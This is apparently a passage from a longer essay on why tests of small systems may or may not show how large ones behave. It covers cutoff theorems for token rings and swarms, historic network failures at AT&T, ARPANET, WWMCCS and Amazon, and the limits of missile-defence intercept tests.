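1. Take any Turing machine, and write a small program that imitates one cell of its tape. The program stores the symbol in the cell and whether the machine is currently reading it.
2. Connect n copies of this program in a row. Together they can imitate the machine for as long as it needs no more than n cells.
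3. Make the parts raise an alarm if the machine stops.

A machine that stops has used only a finite number of cells, so a long enough row will raise the alarm, but no row will if the machine never stops. The alarm therefore stays off at every size exactly when the machine runs for ever, and a procedure that could always decide whether the alarm stays off at every size would solve the halting problem.

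A fault in such a system can stay hidden up to a very large size. In 2024, an online group of researchers proved that, among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that eventually stop, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. That machine uses a little over 12,000 cells of tape. A row of parts imitating it would pass every possible test with up to 12,000 parts but raise the alarm at a slightly larger size, even though the program in each part is tiny.

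Nobody would build a shield this way on purpose. The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but engineers may still find a proof for a particular system. The same limit applies to AI theorem provers, however good they become.

Recent work has found the same obstacle in more specialised settings. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) proves that the question for all sizes can be undecidable even when a computer could settle each size separately. In *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026), the proof uses a group of identical processes to perform calculations. One process controls the calculation, and the number of others waiting at a certain point in their program represents a stored number. A larger group can store larger numbers, so it can do things that no smaller group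 can.

### How four stations can settle the matter for a thousand

In 1995, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found a class of systems for which the problem becomes solvable and often easy. In these systems, the parts form a ring and pass a token in one direction. The token is only a signal, and a part can take certain actions only while holding it. Such rings have a cutoff size. If a property holds in every ring up to that size, it provably holds in every larger ring.

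Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, gives cutoffs for four kinds of property:

| What the property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | A part that asks for a turn eventually gets one | 2 |
| Each part and the next one | Neighbours never fire at the same time | 3 |
| Any two parts | No two parts ever fire at the same time | 4 |
| A part, the next one and any third | No third part starts between a part and its neighbour | 5 |

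These numbers do not depend on which program the parts run. The proof starts from the fact that the ring looks the same from every position, so a property holds for all pairs if it holds for the pairs that include one chosen part.

The rest of the ring then affects the chosen part only by delaying the token. That part passes the token on and later gets it back, with no information about where it has been. One part in between has the same effect as a thousand, so a single part can replace any unbroken stretch of parts that the property does not mention.

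In a large ring, the second of two parts may come directly after the first, directly before it, or be separated from it by other parts on both sides. Replacing each stretch between them with a single part reduces the last arrangement to a ring of four. That ring also contains examples of the other two arrangements, so the result for a ring of four holds for every larger ring. Engineers check rings of two and three separately.

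Suppose several radar stations have to start long scans in strict rotation, and they keep the order by passing a token. A station that receives the token starts a scan and passes the token on. If the station is still busy with its previous scan, it keeps the token until it has finished and started a new one. This is a version of a scheduler designed by the computer scientist Robin Milner, which Lipparini (2019) models in *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification* with seven states for each part.

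The engineers want to prove that no station ever starts twice without every other station starting in between. This is a property of pairs, so the cutoff is 4. Once one station has the token, a ring of n stations can reach n(3 × 2ⁿ − 2) different states, which is 20 for two stations, 66 for three and 184 for four. A computer can explore all 270 states in an instant. If the property holds in these three rings, the theorem guarantees that it also holds in a ring of a hundred stations, which has about 4 × 10³² states, far too many to explore.

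Suppose a programmer tries to save time by letting a busy station pass the token on without starting a scan. Station 1 can then finish early, send the token past station 2, which is still busy, and start again out of turn. This fault appears with only two stations. By the theorem, any station program that meets the conditions of the proof and can break the rotation in a ring of a thousand can also break it in a ring of four or fewer.

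The engineers have to explore every state of the small rings to draw this conclusion. If they only ran four stations for a week and saw no fault, they could not use the theorem to rule out faults in a hundred stations, or even in the same four the following week.

### How the ring hides its size

The proof works because a part in the ring has no way of finding out how many others there are. It needs these conditions:

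- Every part runs the same program, which has a finite number of states.
- The token is the only thing that passes between parts, and it carries no data.
- A part that receives the token eventually passes it on, always in the same direction.
- The property mentions a fixed, small number of parts and does not count steps.

Small changes to these conditions can make the problem undecidable. Namjoshi proved that letting the token carry a single bit is enough, because the parts can then together simulate a computer whose memory grows with the ring. No cutoff can exist for such systems in general, since checking every size up to the cutoff would decide the problem.

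Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) studied networks of other shapes in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*. For a property that mentions k parts, they found a cutoff of 2k for rings and k + 1 for two other shapes: networks where every part is linked to every other, and stars, where every part is linked to one central part. But if the parts can choose which direction to send the token in and which direction to receive it from, the problem is undecidable, even for a two-way ring and a property of one part.

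The ring theorem covers properties of pairs of stations, such as "no two stations fire at the same time", but not properties of the whole group, such as "at least 90 per cent of the stations are working". Much of what a shield's owners want to know, including how many warheads it will stop, is a property of the whole group.

A cutoff can also be too large to use. In some systems, a part can take certain actions only if at least one other part is in a particular state. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives the cutoff for these systems as the number of states of one part plus two. If a part has seven states, that means checking systems of up to nine parts. But a part that stores a single 32-bit number has over four billion states, and a tracking program stores far more than that.

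The tracking program that halts when its five-hundredth track opens does not contradict any of these theorems. It keeps a count of its tracks, so the number of targets affects what it does, whereas a part in the ring cannot count the others. Premise 4 is safest where designers have deliberately kept such information from the parts.

The Eastport panel wanted designers to choose an architecture that engineers could test, and cutoff theorems are a good reason to do so. Designers can restrict what the parts exchange until a theorem applies. In *Parameterized Synthesis*, Jacobs and Bloem (2014) use such a theorem to have a computer write the program for the parts. The computer searches for a program that works in a few small rings, and the theorem shows that it works in rings of every size. They demonstrated this with a simple program that shares out access among any number of users.

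Namjoshi also used related methods to verify SAE J1850, a car-industry standard for exchanging data over a single wire. Several units may start transmitting at once, and the protocol has to select one of them. The proof covers any number of units.

### Swarms of any size

Robot swarms seem well suited to these methods because their members usually run the same simple program. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues point out in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* that it is hard to write rules for one robot that guarantee how the group will behave. A proof that covers every size would be especially useful because the size of a swarm often changes during a mission.

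*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) presents a technique for finding a cutoff for systems of software agents or robots. If the technique finds one, engineers can check a single system of that size and draw a conclusion about any number of agents. Kouvaros's doctoral thesis describes a complete cutoff procedure for one class of systems and a tool, MCMAS-P, that applies this and other methods. The thesis reports results for foraging, in which robots search an area and bring back what they find, and for aggregation, in which scattered robots gather in one place.

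Other swarms need a different method, called counter abstraction. A computer counts how many robots are in each state, without tracking which robots they are. It can also treat all large counts alike. Suppose each robot can be in any one of ten states, and the computer records only whether each state is empty or occupied. This gives at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations for a swarm of any size. The simplified model may include behaviour that no real swarm could show, so a violation in the model may be a false alarm. But if a suitable property holds in the model, it holds in every swarm that the model covers.

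Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) used this method in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* to study the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot counts the neighbours it can hear and turns back if there are too few. Their later paper, *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, applies a similar approach to robots that have to agree on an opinion.

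These are simple algorithms, and a proof about one covers only its finite model. In the alpha algorithm, for instance, a real robot's radio range depends on walls, weather and battery charge. *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (2025) applies counting to more realistic networks, which grow according to stated rules, but also proves that the exact problem is undecidable for them. Researchers are still studying even one-way rings. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (2026) deals with livelock, in which the parts stay busy without making progress.

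Neural-network controllers make each drone harder to check, but they don't necessarily increase the number of drones that must be checked. A trained network with fixed weights, running on a digital computer, has a finite number of states. A ring of drones with such controllers could therefore meet the conditions of Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem, and the cutoff for properties of pairs would still be 4. Someone would then have to check everything that four drones could do. That would be very hard, because even a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms.

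### Where a defence breaks the conditions

The ring theorem assumes identical parts, but the Eastport panel wanted satellites from several companies. A proof may still be possible for a mixed force, because some results in this field allow several kinds of part, though engineers would have to consider more combinations. They would also have to recheck the small configurations after each change to a program.

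The theory is harder to apply when components share physical space. Adding a station to the ring does not change the conditions for the others, but adding drones to the same airspace brings them closer together, so each has more neighbours to avoid and more radio signals to contend with. Crowding has caused problems even in hardware as repetitive as memory chips. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that repeatedly reading one row of memory cells could change the data in neighbouring rows. Manufacturers had packed the cells so tightly that one row could disturb another without any designed connection between them.

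Satellites in different orbits also keep changing neighbours, so their network is not a fixed ring. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) notes that cutoffs are harder to work with when a network can become more complex as it grows. Unreliable radio links can make the mathematics easier. Bloem and colleagues survey networks in which each part broadcasts only to others within range. For many such networks, no general procedure can decide whether some part can ever reach a bad state. Such a procedure does exist if any message may get lost, because the parts can then no longer coordinate precisely enough to simulate a computer.

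The ring theorem guarantees only that each station will eventually get its turn, not that it will do so by a deadline. The wait grows with the number of stations. If each station holds the token for a hundredth of a second, the token gets round a ring of four in 0.04 seconds and a ring of a thousand in ten seconds. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second covers 80 kilometres while its station waits ten seconds to send a correction.

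*Promptness and Bounded Fairness* derives cutoffs for systems in which every part receives the token at least once within a set number of steps. But a token needs at least n steps to visit n parts, so no fixed limit can hold for rings of every size. Parnas noted that programmers often build this kind of software with a schedule for the heaviest expected load. If the real load is heavier, a program can give correct answers too late to use.

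Sensors that work only some of the time also make it harder to extend a result from a small system to a large one. The 1,000-part chain that works only 37 per cent of the time would work 99.6 per cent of the time if it had four parts. A requirement that all the parts work at once with at least 99 per cent probability therefore holds in the small system and fails in the large one. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* shows that verifying swarms of any size is undecidable when the robots behave probabilistically. The paper gives a procedure that can settle some cases but not all.

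An enemy can also remove stations. If a missile destroys the station that holds the token, every other station waits forever. The survivors could create a new token, but they must first agree which of them will do it. In the method Lipparini describes, each station has its own identity number and sends it round the ring until one station wins. The stations are then no longer identical and their messages carry data, so the original theorem doesn't apply.

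Some losses are easier to include. *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) shows how to calculate the largest proportion of faulty agents that a system of any size can tolerate. If that proportion were one in five for some swarm, its owners could expect a swarm of 1,000 drones to tolerate 200 faulty ones, as long as the faults were of the kinds in the model. A decoy that deceived every drone, or a bug they all shared, would exceed that limit at once.

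### The small-scope hypothesis

Most engineers who check only small cases have no cutoff theorem to rely on. Their usual justification is that most faults in a design show up in some small case, an idea that Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named the small-scope hypothesis. Jackson's tool Alloy applies this idea by searching every case of a design up to a chosen size, for example every arrangement of up to five users and five files.

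The small-scope hypothesis is an empirical claim about the mistakes people tend to make. A proved cutoff covers every fault that violates the property in question, but only for systems that meet the theorem's conditions. The hypothesis applies much more widely, but it concerns only most faults, so nobody can be sure in advance that it covers a particular one. Namjoshi compared checking a few sizes of a protocol to testing, with "all of the disadvantages that go with it".

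Neither idea gives much support to an exercise with a few satellites. Alloy and a model checker both examine every case within their limits, whereas an exercise covers only a handful of the situations that even a small configuration could meet. An exercise is still useful, because real satellites may reveal something the designers left out of their model. To get both benefits, engineers would have to check a model of the small configuration exhaustively and also run the real one.

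The small-scope hypothesis also becomes less reassuring as engineers use it. Suppose a design has a hundred faults, and 98 of them show up in small cases. Engineers who check every small case and repair what they find will have a much better system. But the two remaining faults appear only at larger sizes, so further checks of small cases will not reveal them.

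## How large networks have failed in ways small tests missed

Premise 4 is that behaviour does not change with the number of parts or targets. This premise can fail badly in even a simple radio network. Suppose N radios share a channel that can carry one message per time slot, and each radio sends in each slot with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If two or more radios send at once, their messages collide and none gets through. A message therefore arrives only if the other N − 1 radios stay silent, which happens with probability 0.95^(N − 1).

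| Radios | Chance that a message gets through | Messages delivered in 100 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 20 |
| 20 | 38% | 38 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3 |

An engineer who tested five radios and multiplied the result by twenty would expect 100 radios to deliver over 400 messages in 100 slots, but the channel can carry at most 100. Testing twenty radios might not reveal the problem either, because they deliver nearly twice as many messages as five, and an engineer who looked only at the total would think the network was scaling well.

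The remedy is for each radio to send less often. If each of the 100 radios sends with probability 0.01, the channel delivers 37 messages in 100 slots. But each radio gets a message through only about once in 270 slots, compared with once in 25 when there were five radios. Setting the right probability also requires a rough count of the radios, which a token ring doesn't need.

Engineers can predict this collapse from small tests because they know the formula, but several real networks have failed for reasons that nobody had included in a formula beforehand.

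### The telephone network as a model for SDI

Supporters of SDI could point to the American public telephone network, which covered a continent, relied on software and seldom stopped working. Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories and a former chairman of the Defense Science Board, told a Senate committee that "comparable terrestrial systems" had already demonstrated most of the essential attributes of battle management. He thought the telephone network was the most relevant of these systems.

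The Office of Technology Assessment examined this comparison in 1988. It listed seven traits that lead people to trust a large system, and compared SDI with Safeguard and the telephone network:

| Trait | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hard use in real conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
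| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A design that is simple | Yes | ? | Unknown |
| A carefully controlled development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Telephone engineers can measure the traffic on their network, and they design most of its signals themselves. If a switching centre fails, they reroute calls while they repair it. If a new kind of switch works badly, they can put the old kind back. A shield would first face real working conditions in a nuclear war, when its owners could do none of this. Safeguard was never used in combat either, but its engineers could draw on a long line of earlier defences. One of these, a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, eventually achieved a 90 per cent success rate against V-1 flying bombs.

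Even with these advantages, new telephone equipment caused trouble. A group of people who designed and maintained Bell Laboratories' switching systems wrote to Congress that, despite rigorous tests, new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network. They estimated that its software contained about one error per thousand lines at that point. Adams cites an early estimate of 10 million lines for SDI's software. At the same rate, that software would have contained about 10,000 errors.

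The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a significant probability that a software error would cause the shield to fail catastrophically in its first battle. It based this judgement on experience with other large systems and gave no figure. It also concluded that there was no good way to know whether the software would get gradually worse or suddenly collapse as an attack grew, which bears directly on premise 4. Better methods of finding errors could make failures rarer, but they would not settle that question.

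### How recovering switches brought down their neighbours

Less than two years later, AT&T's long-distance telephone network collapsed. It had 114 large switches, all running the same program. Kemp (1990), in *AT&T Crash Statement*, reproduces the company's own account of what happened on the afternoon of 15 January 1990:

1. A switch in New York had a minor hardware fault. It stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it reset itself, and sent messages asking other switches to hold their calls.
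2. The other switches recorded that New York was out of service.
3. New York recovered and began sending out calls. When the first of these reached another switch, a processor there began updating its records to show that New York was back.
4. A software error left this processor vulnerable for several seconds. If two more calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged its data, and it shut down to reset itself.
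5. A duplicate processor took over, but another closely spaced pair of calls could shut that down too. The switch then lost contact with the signalling network that connected it to the others.
6. The same thing happened at one switch after another. Each switch that recovered sent out calls that could disable its neighbours.

The failure lasted nine hours and blocked over 50 million calls, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, which traces it to one line in the recovery software. The programmers had put a C "break" statement inside an "if" clause that was itself inside a "switch" clause. The statement made the computer leave the entire "switch" clause, skipping work it should have done.

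AT&T had installed the faulty program in mid-December, as part of an update to help switches reach a backup signalling network more quickly. Its engineers had tested the update rigorously in the laboratory, and the network then ran on it for a month before failing on 15 January. That day was a public holiday with fewer calls than a normal Monday, so unusually heavy traffic did not cause the failure.

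A laboratory could easily miss such a fault, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each processor is vulnerable for five seconds, and calls from the recovering switch arrive at random. At two calls a second, there is about an 18 per cent chance that two of them arrive close enough together to disable the processor. The duplicate then has the same chance of going down, so the chance that the switch loses contact is about 3 per cent. At ten calls a second, that chance rises to about 99 per cent, because five times as many calls produce 25 times as many close pairs.

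The number of switches matters too. If a recovering switch has about a 3 per cent chance of disabling each neighbour, it disables an average of 0.07 switches in a laboratory test with two neighbours, and the failure nearly always ends there. A switch that exchanges calls with 113 others disables almost four on average, and each of those can disable almost four more. Engineers could therefore run the three-switch test thousands of times and measure the risk to each neighbour correctly without ever seeing a failure spread through a large network.

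AT&T's engineers stabilised the network that night by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, so fewer messages reached the vulnerable processors. The next day they went back to the old program, searched the new one for errors and reproduced the fault in the laboratory. They could do this without a copy of the national network because they now knew roughly what to look for.

The telephone network was brought down by messages its switches sent each other about being out of service and working again. Battle groups would have a use for similar messages, because they can cover for a failed neighbour much more efficiently if they receive a signal that it has failed, and they need another signal when it is working again. The Eastport panel could fairly have replied that the switches were too tightly coupled. Satellites that never exchanged such messages could not fail in this way, but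 they would cover for each other much less efficiently.

Equipment added to cope with failures can also cause them. The space shuttle had four computers running the same flight program and a fifth running a different program as a backup. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the backup could not synchronise with the other four during an early launch attempt, and NASA had to postpone the launch 20 minutes before lift-off.

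### Three reports that went round for ever

On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, became unusable for several hours. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains how a few missing bits caused the failure.

The network consisted of small computers, or nodes, joined by telephone lines. At least once a minute, each node sent all the others a report on the state of its lines. It numbered its reports from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so the highest number was not always the newest. The nodes therefore treated report n as later than report m if

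n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or n < m and m − n > 32.

When a node received a later report than the one it had, it kept the new report and sent copies to all its neighbours. It discarded any other report. This worked well when the reports in circulation had numbers close together, as they normally did.

Rosen's best explanation is that a node with faulty hardware had to send report 44 more than once and lost part of its number each time. In binary, 44 is 101100. Losing the last 1 makes it 101000, which is 40, and losing the first 1 as well makes it 001000, which is 8. By the rule, 44 is later than 40, 40 is later than 8, and 8 is later than 44. Each report could therefore always replace another, so the nodes kept passing all three around. The reports filled the nodes' memory and left no room for the short messages that checked whether the lines were working, so the nodes stopped using lines that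 still worked.

The operators restarted several nodes in their own building. These worked well until the operators reconnected them to the network. Their neighbours then sent them the same three reports and they failed again, even though the node that had issued the original report was no longer connected. Before they were reconnected, the restarted nodes would have passed a component test in the middle of the outage.

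Restarting every node at the same moment would have fixed the problem immediately. But the operators could control distant nodes only through the network, so they had to send each one an instruction to ignore the three reports. This took hours instead of the usual few minutes.

The designers had guarded against missing bits while reports travelled between nodes by giving each report a checksum, a number that reveals whether data has changed. They had not protected the copies in each node's memory in the same way, because constant checking would have used too much computing power to prevent something that might happen once a year. This was reasonable for a research network, which can survive an afternoon's failure each year, but a failure that rare could still matter for a defence system, which might be needed for only one afternoon.

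Unlike the AT&T collapse, this failure could have happened in a network of just two working nodes, which could have passed the three reports back and forth indefinitely. A computer could also have found the flaw without any network, by trying the rule on all 41,664 ways to choose three numbers from 64. The designers missed the flaw because they believed that reports 8, 40 and 44 could never be in circulation together. Rosen's remedy was to change "≤ 32" to "< 32" in the rule, so that 40 would no longer count as later than 8.

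### A military network that was unreliable from the start

Adams uses a military example to argue that connecting more parts can ruin a system's performance. The World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) carried messages between American commanders and civilian leaders. In Adams's account, it handled messages at a satisfactory rate in routine use, but its performance fell sharply in an exercise when more regional centres joined. Records from the period support only part of this account.

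The best-documented exercise is Prime Target, in March 1977, when six sites used a prototype network that linked the system's computers. Pearson's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, a history of the system, gives the results for the four sites that kept statistics:

| Site | Attempts to use the network | Ended by a hardware or software failure |
|---|---|---|
| European Command | 124 | 54 (44%) |
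| Atlantic Command | 295 | 132 (45%) |
| Tactical Air Command | 63 | 44 (70%) |
| Readiness Command | 290 | 247 (85%) |
| Total | 772 | 477 (62%) |

The individual parts had seemed much better than this in tests the year before. The main components were available between 92 and 99 per cent of the time on average, according to *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. The Pentagon used these figures to defend the network. The auditors replied that a component can be available and still not work dependably with the others.

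Good components can also add up to a poor network. In Prime Target, each site had about seven components that all had to work. If each component is 99 per cent reliable and they fail independently, a site works 93 per cent of the time, and all six sites work together only 66 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a component reliability of 97.7 per cent would produce the 38 per cent success rate in Prime Target, so the long chain of parts may be enough to explain that result. The calculation assumes that every attempt depended on all six sites, and Pearson reports that the whole network did seem to go down whenever one site did.

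There is less evidence that growth caused the trouble. The network failed about half the time in its first integration test in early 1975, and by March 1976 it was failing roughly every 35 minutes. More sites joined later that year, but engineers were also making emergency corrections to the software, many of which contained new errors. Either change could have made the network worse. WWMCCS is good evidence that component figures can mislead, but it does not show that a small network that worked well became unreliable as it grew.

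The network also had trouble recovering from interruptions. During the 1978 crisis in Guyana, a power cut disconnected the Joint Chiefs of Staff's crisis team from a teleconference. The computer still listed the team as signed on and would not let it sign on again, so the team was out of contact for over an hour.

### Why three machines are usually enough

There is good evidence that most faults in large networks can also appear in small ones. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues published a study of 198 failures that users had reported in five programs that store or process data on many computers. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2021), a summary of the study, lists the programs as Cassandra, HBase, Redis and two parts of Hadoop. All five are built to keep working when individual computers fail, and companies often run them on very large numbers of machines. Yet McCaffrey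 (2016), in a talk about the study also called *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, reports that three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 per cent of the failures.

This result supports premise 4 and is also what the small-scope hypothesis would predict. Most of the catastrophic failures involved mistakes in error-handling code, which is also where AT&T's faulty line was. Engineers could have prevented a majority of these failures by deliberately causing each error and watching what the program did.

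However, reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. McCaffrey reports that 77 per cent of the failures required more than one event, such as a computer restarting or a user deleting a file, though most needed no more than three. Of the failures that needed several events, 88 per cent needed them in a particular order.

Suppose 100 kinds of event can happen in a system, and a certain failure requires three of them in the right order. An engineer with a record of the failure needs to try only one sequence. Without that record, there are a million possible sequences to try, which would take almost two years at one a minute, and the failure might also depend on the exact timing or data.

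Daily use of a large network exposes rare faults by accident. Suppose the sequence of events that triggers a fault occurs once in every 10,000 days of running one machine. A company with 10,000 machines will see the failure about once a day, while a laboratory with three machines will see it about once in nine years. Three machines are enough to produce the fault, but a company will almost certainly discover it in the large network first. The company can then repair the fault and carry on, whereas a shield will have no records from earlier battles to reveal such faults.

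The study may also have favoured failures that are easy to reproduce, because a fault that appears only with 5,000 machines and leaves no clear trace is harder for users to describe and for researchers to study. Counting machines also leaves out how much work they are doing. A fault like AT&T's could appear with two switches, but only if the calls between them came close enough together.

### Bugs that need a large system

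Some faults depend on a system's size. In 2017, a group led by researchers at the University of Chicago called them scalability bugs, whose symptoms usually appear in large deployments but not in small or medium ones. The group used their paper's subtitle to warn that testing with 100 machines is not enough.

One example comes from Cassandra, a database that runs across many machines. The machines regularly exchange short messages to show that they are still running. When a machine joined or left the group, the others had to recalculate which of them should hold which data. The time this took grew at least as fast as the cube of the number of machines. With cubic growth, a calculation that takes a thousandth of a second with ten machines would take one second with 100 and eight seconds with 200. The messages waited in a queue during the calculation, and machines began to mark working machines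 as failed.

Small tests can give warning of such a bug if engineers time the right calculation. If they timed this one with 10, 20 and 40 machines, they would find that it took eight times as long with each doubling, and they could estimate when it would become too slow. But a large program contains thousands of calculations, and any of them might be the one whose running time grows too fast. Cassandra would pass a test at all three sizes if the test checked only whether its answers were right.

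A shield's tracking software could have the same weakness. If it compares every new sighting with every existing track, fifty objects require 2,500 comparisons. A hundred thousand objects, fewer than the number of decoys planners expected, require ten billion.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A system can also pass a test at full load and later fail at the same load. In a metastable failure, a temporary disturbance overloads a system, and the system's own reaction keeps it overloaded after the disturbance ends. Computer scientists named this pattern in 2021, but the earlier AT&T and ARPANET failures both fit it. AT&T's hardware fault in New York lasted only a few seconds, and the node that issued the ARPANET report was off the network throughout the outage.

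Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If an answer is late, the sender repeats the request once. A fault then stops the server for half a minute. Every waiting sender repeats its request, so 1,400 now arrive each second. When the server restarts, it cannot keep up. It works through a long queue of old requests, so every answer is late and every sender repeats its request. The overload ends only if new requests fall below 500 a second, because the server can then handle them even if each arrives twice.

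When this server receives 500 to 1,000 new requests a second, it can be either healthy or stuck, depending on what has just happened to it. A test that starts with a healthy server and sends it 900 requests a second will find nothing wrong. The server can therefore fail under a load it has already handled. The Eastport panel had warned of a different problem, programs that fail under heavier loads than their testers tried.

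Amazon's cloud-computing business had a failure of this kind in October 2025 at its data centres in northern Virginia. According to the company's report, it began when two automated processes interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a major database. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but another part of the cloud did not recover with it.

That part managed the physical servers on which customers run their programs. It kept a lease for each server, a temporary record that it had to renew regularly for the server to accept new work. It needed the database to renew leases, so many expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to restore them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. The system then put the failed attempts back in the queue, which made the delay worse. Amazon described this as "congestive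 collapse".

The engineers had no established procedure for this. Nearly two hours after the database recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting the management computers a few at a time. This cleared the queues, and the system restored the remaining leases in a little over an hour.

A missile shield could have a similar problem if nuclear explosions interrupted its radio links. When contact returned, every battle group might try to send its tracks at once, just as the attack was producing the most new data. The panel's design would limit the damage, because each group could keep firing using its own sensors. But to find out whether the links would recover, engineers would have to interrupt many groups together and then reconnect them under a heavy load. Amazon was already testing its server management at large scale before the outage, and afterwards it announced additional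 tests of lease recovery.

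## How test conditions differ from battle

The AT&T and ARPANET networks failed without anyone attacking them. A missile shield has an opponent who gains by making the battle differ from the tests. This casts doubt on premise 5, that the tests resemble actual use.

### What an enemy does to an average

Engineers who test an ordinary product can estimate its operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use. They can then test a sample of those conditions and expect a similar score in use, because the score is an average weighted by those frequencies. In a battle the enemy chooses how often each condition occurs, so a defence system's test score may not match its performance.

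Suppose a defence could face ten kinds of attack, which differ in their decoys, jamming and timing. It stops 95 per cent of the warheads in nine of them, but 20 per cent in the tenth. Engineers who test all ten equally will measure an average of 87.5 per cent. An enemy who knows the weakness will use the tenth kind every time, and the defence will stop 20 per cent. If the engineers don't think of the tenth kind, they will measure 95 per cent, and more tests of the other nine will make them more confident in that figure.

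Even 299 successes in a row are evidence of a low failure rate only against attacks selected in the same way as those in the tests. In battle, an enemy who finds one attack that works can keep using it, so the system may fail more often than it did in testing.

Real enemies are less capable than this. They seldom know exactly where a defence is weak, they cannot try out their decoys against it, and their own equipment breaks. An enemy who chose among the ten attacks at random would face the average of 87.5 per cent. The true figure lies between 20 and 87.5 per cent, depending on what the enemy knows, which no test of the defence can measure.

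Realistic conditions affect test results even when the opponent is only playing a part. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether weapons work when troops use them in conditions similar to combat. It found only 89 of 167 systems fully effective between fiscal years 2016 and 2024, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Developers usually test a weapon themselves first, so many of the other 78 had probably done well in easier tests.

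### The American homeland record

GMD, the American defence against long-range missiles, had hit its target in nine or ten of 18 intercept tests by October 2017. None of those tests included the salvos that the United States would fire in a war.

GMD's test record did not improve steadily, with failures in both January and December 2010. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a campaigning group, complained that the tests had not required an interceptor to find a warhead among debris or countermeasures. After three failures in a row, Congress ordered the Pentagon to explain how it would fix the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the reply came seven months late and that government auditors found it had too little detail for Congress to judge the programme.

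The early tests show most clearly how a hit can differ from a hit in battle. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001), in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program*, examined the first four for the Union of Concerned Scientists:

| Date | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | Hit | The kill vehicle could not find the warhead at first |
| January 2000 | Miss | A blocked cooling line put the infrared sensors out of action |
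| July 2000 | Miss | The kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket |
| July 2001 | Hit | A radar stopped recording tracks about a minute before impact |

The four tests were nearly identical. The target and the interceptor flew the same paths to the same meeting point, at a time of day when the sun was behind the interceptor. Besides any debris, the defence had to tell apart only the target missile's mock warhead, one round balloon, and the bus that had carried them.

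The testers also gave the defence system data in advance on how each object would look to its radar and infrared sensors. Its computers then had to match the sensor measurements to these data, and the balloon looked very different from the warhead. Gronlund and colleagues concluded that the tests revealed very little about whether the system could recognise a warhead in a real attack, when the United States would be unlikely to have such information.

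Mishaps in two flight tests suggest that the balloon decoy may have made the warhead easier to find. In October 1999, the kill vehicle was pointing the wrong way and at first saw none of the objects. It then found the bright balloon and steered towards it until the warhead came into view nearby, although DOT&E thought that it would probably have found the warhead without the balloon. In July 2000, the balloon failed to inflate properly. The head of the missile-defence agency said, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect," even though a failed decoy should make the defence's task easier. The kill vehicle then failed to separate, so nobody learned how serious the problem was.

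An enemy could also disguise the warhead instead of building decoys that imitate it, for example by putting it inside one of many balloons. The defence would then have no typical warhead to look for, even if its engineers knew the enemy's designs well.

The defence had two other advantages in these tests. A radio beacon on the mock warhead helped the computers predict the meeting point to within about 400 metres in July 2001, so the interceptor flew almost straight at the warhead. The two also approached each other at only 7.4 kilometres a second, about half the speed expected in a real interception. In the July 2001 test, the kill vehicle detected the group of objects from 700 kilometres away, identified the warhead 63 seconds later and hit it after another 31 seconds. At twice the speed, the whole approach would have lasted about 47 seconds. The kill vehicle might have identified the warhead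 sooner, because the objects would have come into clear view faster, but if it had done so at the same distance, it would have had only about 15 seconds left to steer.

### The case for testing in steps

The Missile Defense Agency, then called the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, never presented these tests as realistic battles. General Willie Nance, who ran the programme, said their main purpose was to show that one object could hit another in space, and that they were not meant to be demanding trials of telling warheads from decoys. The agency used the beacon because it had no suitable radar in the right place to track the target early in its flight. Its software could follow only single objects at the time, and the agency expected to need about another year before it could work from a track of the whole group. It planned to repeat the July 2001 test to gain confidence in the equipment.

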